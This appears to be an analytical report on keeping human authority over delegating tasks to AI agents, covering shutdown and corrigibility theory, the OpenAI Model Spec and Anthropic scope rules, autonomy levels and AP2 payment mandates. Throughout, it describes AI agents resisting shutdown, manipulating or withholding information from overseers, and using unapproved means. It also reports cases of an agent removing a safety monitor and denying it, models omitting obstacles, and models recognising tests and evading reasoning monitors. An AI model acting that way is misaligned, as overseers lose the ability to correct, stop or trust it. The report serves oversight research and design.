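|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person doesn't know which code she is approving. She does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff over all four cases is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking, since the worst it can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. The expected payoff rises to 7/4 because the person can infer from being asked that the code is the newer one.

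In this model, an agent that shares the person's interests completely, and deals with a perfectly rational person, may still do best by sometimes not asking. Acting without asking and disabling the off switch are the same action in the model, which makes the result sound more alarming than it is for most software. An assistant that runs harmless code without asking can usually still be switched off. Read that way, the example supports open delegation, in which the agent should decide the steps where it knows enough and any damage would be small, and ask about the rest.

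Garber and colleagues also show that the agent can always leave the decision to the person when she knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to ask her when it knows everything she knows. The business trip fits neither case, because only the manager knows how likely the client is to cancel and only the agent knows the fare conditions.

Giving a person more information can make an AI assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If she sees the full number, the best assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also make it ask less.

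The result most relevant to oversight is that giving a person more information can lower the expected payoff if she draws no conclusions from the fact that the assistant has asked her. An assistant that chose what she sees could therefore have a reason to show her less. It would do so for her own good, but a manager no longer decides very much if her agent withholds fare conditions because she handles them badly.

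### Making the agent neutral about when it ends

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to remove the agent's reason for resisting without relying on its beliefs about people. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, if an agent prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses the button to the outcome it expects when somebody does, it will reliably prevent the press. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

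*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents so that they don't have that preference. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is everything that happens from the start of the agent's run to its end. An agent that satisfies POST may prefer one three-hour run to another, but it has no preference between any three-hour run and any five-hour run. This lack of preference is more robust than valuing the two runs equally. If the agent valued them equally, adding a small bonus to one would make the agent prefer it, whereas an agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference.

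Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a property called Neutrality+. An agent with this property maximises expected utility as though it couldn't affect how likely it is to be shut down at each moment. Unlike the indifferent agent, which plans as if it won't be shut down, it takes the chance of an early shutdown into account without trying to change it.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. trained simple agents to move around grids, rewarding them for doing well at each run length and for choosing at random between lengths. The agents learned to do both. Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral between lengths gives up a lot. In one grid, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent moves onto a certain square, and only the longer run leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent takes the longer run, but a neutral one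 picks between the two lengths at random, and would do so however many coins the longer run offered.

Thorstad also doubts that the 2024 theorem describes an agent that someone has asked to stop. A dog may prefer eating what it found in the street to dropping it, but still drop it when its owner says so. An agent that cares what people want may also rank its options differently after a request, partly because the request suggests that carrying on is risky. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if the agent cares about the right thing.

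POST removes the agent's reason to influence when it stops, but the agent still has preferences among runs of equal length. It might book more in an hour by not mentioning a fare that the manager would have refused.

### Keeping "whether" restricts "how"

Armstrong begins with a guard who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This might not stop the AI, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonators or the guard. A button gives someone authority only if she can still judge for herself when to press it, and an agent that is free to use any means could influence her judgment.

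Carey and Everitt use the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could ignore a request to end the conversation by opening a new window. It could also steer the conversation so that the person never makes the request, in which case a perfectly obedient chatbot would run all night. They therefore define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three conditions:

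- **Obedience.** If the person asks the system to shut down, it and any helpers it created shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting it continue has a lower expected value for her than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the system down has an expected value of at least 0 for the person, where 0 is a neutral outcome.

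Without caution, an agent could obey every order and still avoid being stopped by making itself indispensable. Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent doesn't harm the person on average. Stopping is no worse than neutral for her. If continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good for her as stopping.

Each condition rules out some means for the trip agent. It can't pass the hotel search to a second agent that wouldn't receive the manager's stop. It can't bury the words "non-refundable" in a long note. Buying the $1,400 ticket before the manager has confirmed the trip slightly breaches the caution condition, because stopping the agent afterwards leaves the firm with a loss. Nobody prohibited these steps when she handed over the task, and an agent judged only by the finished itinerary might take all of them.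 The trip agent can still choose the airline, the hotel, the booking sites and the order of the work.

So a person who keeps control over whether an AI acts can't give it complete freedom over how it acts. She has to withhold any means that would affect her information, her judgement, whether the switch works, or how difficult or damaging it would be to use. Otherwise the AI can make her authority ineffective without ever disobeying her.

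Vigilance is demanding because Carey and Everitt calculate the expected value from what the agent will actually do, whether or not the person can see it. A manager who can't tell what her agent is buying can still be vigilant, but only by stopping it more often than she would need to if she knew. If the agent reports badly, she therefore loses either control or useful work.

Even these conditions don't exclude all manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the manipulation, a vigilant person has no reason to stop the agent. Soares and colleagues' conditions are stricter, since they rule out manipulation even if the person ends up better off. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "corrigibility" more broadly still, for an AI that helps people stay informed about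 what it is doing, correct their mistakes in building it and remain in effective control of their resources. A trip agent that is corrigible in this sense would tell the manager about the annual membership attached to the booking site's "confirm" button, even if she was never going to call off the trip. This broader notion limits the agent's means throughout the task, not only when someone might stop it.

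An agent can also stop in more than one way. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent in charge of a building site should halt its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or spend days taking down what it has built. If the manager says "stop" when the agent has booked the flights but not the hotel, it could keep the seats or cancel them while cancellation is free. Unless she says which, the agent chooses, and part of the decision to stop becomes a decision about how to act.

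The main difficulty with shutdown instructability is building it, because vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if anyone could write that down, the person's instructions would be much less necessary. They suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer small or reversible effects. Their theorem requires vigilance in every case, and none of these approximations ensures it.

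### Ranking the values or pricing the questions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single score with five separate ones, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises

α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅,

with each weight smaller than the one before. The gaps between them are large enough that success at the task can't make up for a breach higher on the list. For example, *U*₁ is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts by itself or shuts itself off. Nayebi requires α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅, where *B* is the most that the task can be worth.

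This agent always asks, even when the person errs often, whereas the agent in the off-switch game stops asking in that case. How much this burdens the manager depends on whether an action is a single booking step or the whole trip, which the ranking doesn't specify.

The truthfulness value also has a gap, because it scores only whether the messages the agent sends are true. An agent can get full marks without mentioning the fare conditions. The penalty for irreversible effects may catch some of these omissions, since buying a non-refundable ticket closes off options.

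Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. One could build an agent that violates it if and only if a given program eventually finishes, and computer scientists have long known that no procedure can predict this for all programs. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but this is less reassuring for an assistant that runs for years than for a trip that takes an afternoon. Nayebi adds that the available measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (roughly word fragments), and that agents working for hours will need richer training data.

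In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) keep the agent from asking constantly by penalizing each question. At every step, the agent chooses to "play" (act by itself) or "ask", and the person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. If the agent plays, it does what it planned, even if she chose to oversee. Overman and Bayati deliberately omit an override to study what would lead an agent to submit to oversight when nobody can force it to.

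They prove that if the agent gains by switching from "ask" to "play" at some point, the person doesn't lose by it. The proof assumes that when either side changes its own behaviour, its gain or loss matches the change in one shared quantity, and that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Both assumptions hold automatically if the agent and the person receive the same reward, but the result is then nearly a tautology, because whatever is good for the agent is good for the person by definition. The second assumption also excludes people who value having a say, like the respondent to Wheeler and colleagues who wanted to approve major changes.

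Small differences between the rewards weaken the guarantee quickly. If each side's reward departs from the shared one by at most κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, that is 400κ. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as a specification for designers to meet, which seems right, but they don't show that an existing agent meets it.

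The researchers first tested the idea on a grid with lava that the underlying agent had never learned to avoid. The person could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. During training, the share of unsafe runs fell from about 15% to zero, while both players went from intervening about half the time to 28.2% of the time. The researchers then built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools to carry out a vague request, such as placing a first cryptocurrency trade without being told the amount or whether to buy or sell. The agent and the overseer learned to coordinate on the risky steps. But a language model played the human in these tests, so they don't show whether a busy manager would learn to check on the agent at the right moments.

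### Whom a corrigible AI serves

A fully deferential AI serves whoever commands it. If the manager wants false receipts for a trip that never took place, the ideal agent in many of these models proposes a forgery, waits for her approval and produces it. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility and still harm the person on average, or benefit the person on average without being corrigible. The five ranked values guarantee a benefit only if the person reliably shuts the agent down when its action would be worse than stopping. Even then, the guarantee does not extend to the firm that pays for the forged receipts.

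Carey and Everitt agree that human control is "not a panacea" and that designers must add constraints that reduce the user's control when she makes harmful requests. They think control by a democratic process might be better, though it could also produce bad requests. But they argue that controllable systems make it easier to hold designers and users responsible, and guard against AI systems disempowering people altogether.

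The objection is strongest against an AI that obeys every instruction, but authority over delegation doesn't require such obedience. An agent that refuses to forge receipts can still let the manager stop it. Developers' written rules on shutdown have to deal with this difference between refusing a task and refusing to stop. Stopping can also do harm, for instance when the system runs an electricity network. It also remains unclear who counts as the principal. Soares and colleagues write about programmers, whose interests may differ from the manager's, and someone who steals the manager's password can give or withdraw tasks as easily as she can.

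*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to govern AI agents, concludes from the research on corrigibility that nothing built into an agent can guarantee that it will stop. It recommends gates and permissions that limit what a system can do before anyone needs to stop it, along with outside controls that don't depend on its cooperation. The proofs in that research show only that particular designs fail under particular assumptions. But these limits and controls are sensible even for an agent that would probably stop when told, and they also help with bad principals. If the firm's card requires a second signature for any charge above $500, the limit applies to the agent, the manager and the thief with her password.

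## What do developers tell their models about the limits of a task, and do the models keep to them?

A spending limit on the firm's card works even if the agent ignores the manager's wishes, but it covers only payments. For everything else, such as which sites receive the traveller's passport number, she depends on how the developer trained the agent. Two leading developers publish documents describing the behaviour they want and train their models on them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. Both documents include instructions for when a task seems to need more than the user has allowed.

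### A scope for every task

The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root-level rule in a conversation. One of the two root-level rules on the limits of a task requires the model to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy".

The scope specifies which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money or accessing data), and when the model must pause for clarification or approval. It therefore combines limits on goals, effects and resources. In the business trip example, each of these limits, used alone, allowed something it should have blocked.

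OpenAI requires a model that passes work on to ensure that all sub-agents and outside parties keep to the same scope and respect later changes, including a request to stop. Theorists of corrigibility worried that an agent might have no reason to make sure its helpers can be stopped, and this rule requires it to do so. The model also needs explicit authorisation to create sub-agents at all, as it does to hack, deceive, acquire resources or modify itself.

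Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If a manager forgets that her agent is running, the timer stops it, whereas without one it would carry on.

OpenAI requires the model to keep strictly to the scope until the original user or developer approves a change, even if a step outside it "seems to be in the user's best interest". If the model can't finish the task within the scope, or a wider scope would give a much better result, it has to tell the user and ask. So if the only convenient flights would bring the trip to $4,150, the agent reports this and waits for the manager to decide, even if it is right that she would gladly pay the extra $150.

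In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to arrange a business trip to London, with flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant lists its terms, including non-stop flights, three hotel nights, a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the reservations, and asks for corrections. The user hadn't mentioned a budget or a deadline, so the assistant proposed these limits on itself, and she only has to say yes. This is much better than having no list, but she will probably check the listed items without looking for missing ones, such as refunds. The list also has no explicit timer, unless the assistant treats the 24 hours as one.

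A product's design can also set the scope. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who has chosen to have code changes applied automatically asks for a repair, and the assistant edits the code directly. The user agreed to such edits by choosing that setting and doesn't approve each one. OpenAI wants to avoid scopes so narrow that users must confirm trivial actions, because users might then get into the habit of confirming everything.

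OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and any constraints on tools, plus free text for other details. A program can enforce the cost and time limits, but somebody still has to interpret the free text. The $99 membership attached to the booking site's "confirm" button would pass the cost check if the total stayed under $4,000.

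The second root rule covers some of these gaps. It requires the model, even within the scope, to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to avoid "bad surprises", meaning lasting bad outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow. OpenAI counts sending sensitive data to a website as a side effect, so the agent should think before entering the passport number, even though doing so spends no money. In another example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to archive the emails instead and to show her the list of newsletters before unsubscribing. This adds an exchange even though she explicitly asked for deletion, but without it a mistake could lose emails she wanted.

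Before an irreversible step, the model should also prepare for a sudden stop, for instance by making a backup or recording how to undo its work. Stopping the agent halfway through the bookings then causes the manager fewer problems.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason, which is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), compared the new version with the previous one, from August 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model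 Spec*, also went through the differences. Together they report these changes to the rules that matter here:

| Subject | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Root rules first, guidelines last | Same order, now under faithfulness to human intent |
| Limiting side effects | Root rule | User-level rule; large side effects need explicit, specific permission |
| Suspected tests | Treat side effects as real unless told otherwise | Same, still at root level |
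| Shutdown | Evading it must not be a goal | New root section on supporting monitoring, correction and shutdown |
| Delegation | Sub-agents work under the same scope | New wording against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action |

日本時事新聞 doesn't list the scope rules, which include a timer and a ban on exceptions, among the changes in the October revision. Anyone comparing the two versions would probably have noticed if a root rule had been removed, so these rules seem to have remained, although OpenAI may have changed them in an earlier revision.

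Mowshowitz regrets that the rule on side effects is no longer a root rule, but reports an assessment by Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that this makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for users, since they could always approve a wider scope. But under the 2025 text, developers could also override user-level rules, and Mowshowitz finds the order of authority essentially unchanged. A company that builds a booking app on OpenAI's model could therefore turn this rule off, and the manager might never see the instruction.

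The new requirement to get explicit permission should make up for some of this. According to 日本時事新聞, it applies when a side effect would burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, or would affect other people beyond social norms. A request to book a trip doesn't naturally imply joining a membership that renews every year, though a model might not classify $99 as a large burden.

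The new section on oversight clearly helps people who want to be able to stop an agent. The model must cooperate when authorized people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and must obey requests to pause or abandon its work. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring. If it disagrees, it should say so through a legitimate channel where one exists. OpenAI adds that the model can be wrong even when it is confident, and that its judgement doesn't take precedence over the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an agent that was confident enough in its own judgement had no reason to let a fallible person decide.

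OpenAI gives the model more room to judge what people want. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. If a user is about to send an angry email that she may regret, the model can point this out, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

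In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model to stop her ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI thinks the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception or wait, and considers it wrong either to place the order without comment or to refuse. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, describes another example, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed.

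Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples teach the model little about difficult cases, because several considerations already settle the answer. The bank details are one such example, since almost anyone would want the agent to ask. It is harder to know what the agent should do if a regular bill is 15% higher than usual.

When booking the trip, an agent that is faithful to the manager's intent could help where she left something unsaid. If it knows the client might cancel, it should prefer a refundable fare even though she never mentioned refunds. But it might also decide that her $4,000 limit was only approximate. KIberblick reports that OpenAI guards against this by never letting preferences the model infers from context outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. Her stated limits should therefore still hold, while the agent uses more judgement about what she didn't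 state.

### Refusing without resisting

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, but on oversight the constitution is almost as strict as a rule. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, and generally to rank this above its other ethical values. Claude shouldn't deceive the people it works for, sabotage a task, secretly hold back effort, or resist shutdown or retraining. If a request to pause or stop really comes from Anthropic, Claude should comply and voice any disagreement.

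Claude may still refuse a request it considers seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic. The constitution compares this to conscientious objection, in which a person won't take part in a war but doesn't sabotage the army. If the manager asks for forged receipts, Claude may decline openly. It may not pretend to comply and produce a useless forgery, and it must stop if she tells it to.

Anthropic wants Claude not to act against human oversight because nobody can yet check reliably whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to trust. Training might give a model mistaken values without the model noticing, and people would then need to be able to correct it. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude's restraint to depend on accepting this argument, since a clever enough case for an exception could then undo it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude must therefore hold back even when acting against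 oversight would have been good.

The constitution also advises Claude to look for ways to keep working during long tasks, because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. For example, Claude could send a question and work on something else in the meantime, or make choices that people can see and reverse. It should be most willing to wait just before a destructive action. If it sees no way to do the task as specified, it should report that instead of bypassing a safeguard.

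### May the model exceed the grant if it thinks that is better?

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to exceed the limits of a task, but they define those limits differently. OpenAI's 2025 rule limits the model to the scope it has agreed with the user. The model has to ask before going beyond that scope, even for a step that the user would welcome. Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. When they haven't prohibited an action, Claude has to predict whether they would.

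Suppose the traveller's last meeting moves to the following morning, and another hotel night costs $180, which fits the budget. If the agreed scope was three nights, an OpenAI model should ask the manager before booking a fourth. Claude might reasonably book the room if it is confident that the manager would agree, since the stakes are low. That saves her a question, but if Claude has misjudged what she wants, she finds out only afterwards. OpenAI's rule should lead to more interruptions but fewer steps that she would have refused, provided the model recognises where the scope ends. The agents in Anthropic's incident log mostly failed to recognise this, because they thought they were still doing what the user had asked.

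The companies also differ over whether the answer might change. OpenAI forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality, for instance by reporting a user's wrongdoing on their own initiative. It describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal independently. Anthropic believes that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could in principle be compatible with safety once Claude had exhausted other options, but asks Claude to rule it out for now because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough. It expects to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. A manager who relies on today's limits would then need to know when they change.

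### Approved tasks and forbidden means

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the Spec update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. To find out which models fail more often, developers and outside testers give several models the same tasks.

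OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on an earlier model, lists several kinds of these tests. Some check whether the model respects restrictions, such as warnings and the decisions of an automated review. Others check whether it is honest with the user, including one test with a broken search tool. A third group places the model in realistic work environments and looks for misaligned behaviour.

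In November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a smaller model called Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

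An omission of this kind can deprive the manager of what she needs for her next decision, even if the agent has kept to every limit of the task. Suppose she attached a file with the client's address and the agent couldn't open it. The agent guesses which of the client's two offices the meeting is in, books a hotel nearby and writes "all booked". If she knew the agent couldn't open the file, she would send the address or pause the work. Because she doesn't know, she lets the agent continue, and her right to stop it makes no difference.

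The newer models therefore seem better at keeping to the limits of a task but worse, in at least some situations, at telling people what they need to know to enforce or change those limits. OpenAI found that added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so a product's designer can fix much of the problem without retraining the model. But a manager who uses the same model through another company's app benefits only if that company adds similar instructions.

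An agent can also cheat, which here means doing an approved task by means the principal didn't allow. If the manager restricts the agent to two booking sites and it uses a third without telling her because the fare is lower, she gets the trip she approved, but the agent has overruled her on how to arrange it.

Models may differ in how often they keep to a task's limits, and the company that builds an app often chooses the model without consulting the user. If a booking service switches to a cheaper model, the manager's permissions stay the same, but the agent may become more or less likely to keep to them.

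A low cheating rate would not guarantee good reporting, since GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions but still left out obstacles more often in two tests. Where the cheating happens may also not be clear from an average. If a model were tested equally often in 20 scenarios, and cheated every time in one and never in the others, its cheating rate would be 5%. Most managers could use that model safely, but it would be useless to anyone whose work resembled the one scenario.

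Such a score also wouldn't predict how often the model cheats in ordinary use. Testers need scenarios in which cheating is possible and tempting, but many real tasks offer no such temptation, and others may contain temptations that no tester thought of. Comparing models is more informative than any single score, provided that every model faces the same scenarios.

### When the model recognises the test

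OpenAI's results also depend on the model behaving in tests as it would at work. The system card for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. Some of its good behaviour in the simulated workplace could therefore be a response to being tested, though the results don't show how much.

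A model can also make the opposite error. If it takes an office for a simulation, it may conclude that breaking a rule will hurt nobody, and behave worse than it would with a real manager. Both developers try to prevent this reasoning. OpenAI tells its models to treat side effects as real even in what is probably a test, so that test results remain valid for real use. Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is observing it, and to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal.

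Testers can't easily confirm that a model follows this instruction, because they would have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour when it believes the work is real. Reading the model's reasoning helps if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. But the card also reports that Astra was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so reasoning that mentions no suspicion is weaker evidence than it used to be.

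More realistic tests should reduce the problem. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating its own staff's use of Codex. A model will probably find it harder to distinguish these tasks from real work than it would invented tasks. But they still reflect how people at an AI company use a coding agent. An office manager who gives an agent a one-sentence instruction and the firm's payment card may leave it much more to decide.

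## How do people hand over a task while keeping the decision?

A manager who delegates a task by typing one sentence and attaching a payment card gives her AI agent very little information. A different product could require her to correct a plan or sign a list of conditions first. She decides whether to delegate in either case, but the product's design determines which decisions come back to her later and what she knows at that point.

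### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* classifies agents by the role they leave to the user. It defines autonomy as how far the developer has designed an agent to work without the user, regardless of the agent's capability. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. The essay describes how one agent would handle the same request, a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, under five different designs.

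| Role of the user | Who makes the plan | What she can do during the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | The user | Call on the agent for help with a step, and accept or ignore its suggestions |
| **Collaborator** | The agent drafts it and she edits it directly | Do some tasks herself, change the agent's work, take over at any time |
| **Consultant** | The agent, which revises it when she asks | Answer questions, comment, pause the agent and have it redo steps |
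| **Approver** | The agent, which shows it to her without asking for comments | Supply passwords, help when the agent is stuck, approve consequential actions |
| **Observer** | The agent | Read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

A person can keep authority over delegation at every level, since even the observer can start the agent and switch it off. But further down the table she loses the chance to change the work without ending it. For example, an observer who dislikes only the hotel has to stop the whole trip.

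The agent asks both the consultant and the approver questions, but of different kinds. Before writing a report, the consultant's agent might ask what she wants it to look like. The approver's agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. If she refuses, it offers other formats. The person makes the final decision in both roles, but an approver only judges options that the agent has picked.

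*Levels of Autonomy* proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools or moving it to a new environment. The essay also acknowledges that its scale can separate agents with similar risks, such as one that can earn money entirely by itself and one that can do so after one simple approval. Adding an approval step therefore moves an agent down a level but may not give anyone more control.

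### Approving a plan or helping to write it

A consultant sees the plan before the work begins. For the business trip, the plan might be to find flights that arrive before 9 p.m., book the cheapest, book a hotel near the client's office and order a taxi. This is a good time to object because the agent hasn't spent anything yet. If the manager knows the client will collect the traveller, she can have the taxi removed.

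But the agent wrote this plan before it looked at any fares. The cheapest ticket turns out to be non-refundable, and by approving "Book the cheapest" she has approved buying it without knowing that. Approving a plan lets her decide about what the agent could foresee when it wrote the plan. She can decide about anything it discovers later only if it is designed to come back to her.

A collaborator can edit the plan herself. The manager could write "refundable" next to the flight, or choose the flight and leave the hotel to the agent. In the essay's example, the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself and gives the agent the reading. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She learns about obstacles while she can still do something about them. This takes her time, and she has to learn which tasks the agent does well. Joint planning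 seems worthwhile for someone who wants to keep practicing a skill, but most managers wouldn't want it for a hotel booking.

The approver's design replaces the plan with a goal and some limits. Before sending the request, she lists the kinds of action that need her approval, such as logging in to a site, and the agent decides everything else. Refusing an action may not stop the work. If the essay's user declines to supply the key that an analysis tool requires, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Likewise, if a manager refuses the $1,400 ticket, the agent might book two cheaper flights with a night at an airport in between, and it wouldn't have to ask about either if each cost less than her limit.

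*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examined what people contribute when they take part in an AI agent's planning, its execution or both. In a simulation, 248 people used a language-model agent for six everyday tasks, including booking flights and making card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. According to Wheeler and colleagues' summary, the quality of the plan and people's involvement in the execution affected how much they trusted the agent, whether that trust was justified, and how well people and agent performed together. The agent did well when it had a good plan and people took part in the execution where necessary. People also tended to trust plans that merely looked plausible.

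A person can easily reject an obviously bad plan but will probably approve a plausible one with a hidden flaw. The person then needs to be around when the flaw shows up, which is a problem for any design that asks for approval only at the start.

### Signing a mandate

A person can record a purchasing decision in a signed document that other companies check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard for this. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls the document a mandate and defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and from which card or account, and the companies that handle the payment check it.

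The user can sign either before or after the agent chooses what to buy. In "human present" mode, the agent fills a basket, the merchant signs it to confirm its contents and price, and the user then signs to approve that exact purchase. In "human not present" mode, the user signs conditions in advance. When the agent finds something that seems to meet them, it signs for the purchase with its own cryptographic key and sends the merchant both the user's signed conditions and its own signed document.

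| | Approving an exact purchase | Signing conditions for a later one |
|---|---|---|
| **What the manager signs** | This flight at this price from this seller | Which sellers, items and amounts are acceptable |
| **When she signs** | After the agent has filled the basket | Before the agent has found anything |
| **Who signs for the purchase itself** | The manager | The agent |
| **What the merchant checks** | That she approved this basket | That the basket meets her conditions |

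In AP2, the mandate with conditions is "open" and the one for a specific purchase is "closed", which matches Falcone and Castelfranchi's older distinction between open and closed delegation. With a closed mandate, the manager decides whether the specific purchase happens, while with an open one she decides whether purchases of a certain type are allowed and the agent decides about each purchase.

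The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample open mandate for one pair of limited-edition shoes in one size, from one named merchant, for at most $200. The mandate is valid for one hour, and the agent uses it to buy the shoes for $199. These conditions leave the agent almost nothing to decide except when to buy.

Other requests are harder to write down. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to specify because a payment mandate can set a range, as well as limit the payees, payment methods and dates. But the standard conditions on the basket cover only the permitted merchants and the acceptable items, and software recognises an item by its product code. Somebody has to turn "close to the main stage" into a list of product codes, and those codes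 may not exist until the tickets are on sale.

Applied to the business trip, the standard conditions solve some problems and leave others:

- **Many small bookings.** A mandate that the agent may use repeatedly can carry a total budget. Three $450 bookings then count as $1,350, whereas a $500 limit on each purchase would let all of them through.
- **The $99 membership.** The basket may contain only the items on the manager's list, in the right quantities. If the booking site adds the membership as a separate item, the merchant has to reject the purchase. If the membership is only in the terms of sale, the check doesn't catch it.
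- **The non-refundable ticket.** The merchant's record of the sample basket includes a returns policy, but version 0.2 has no standard condition about returns. AP2 lets other organisations define new conditions, so airlines could add one. Until then, the manager would need a list of refundable fares by code.
- **The passport number.** Mandates govern purchases. The agent could type the number into a site that it never buys from.

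When the manager can't express what she wants as a condition, she is better off approving the exact purchase, provided that she is available and reads the fare rules. If the merchant can't tell whether a basket meets her conditions, for example because she didn't ask for a specific product, it can also return an error that makes the agent get her approval for that basket. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent noticing a doubt, but a merchant that wants the sale has little reason to look for doubts.

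The agent works out what the user wants, repeats it back to her and drafts the mandate she signs, including its conditions. The AP2 specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants. It does require the screen where she reads and approves the mandate to run on predictable software with no language model, so the agent can't show her one set of conditions and have her sign another. But if the agent has left out refunds, the mandate on the screen won't mention them.

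AP2's security rules assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as a product page, contains hidden instructions to it. The documentation accepts that a manipulated agent might still choose a bad product, and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage. Suppose the manager signs for any of 20 flights at up to $1,400. She knows the agent can't buy any other flight, but it may not pick the one she would have picked.

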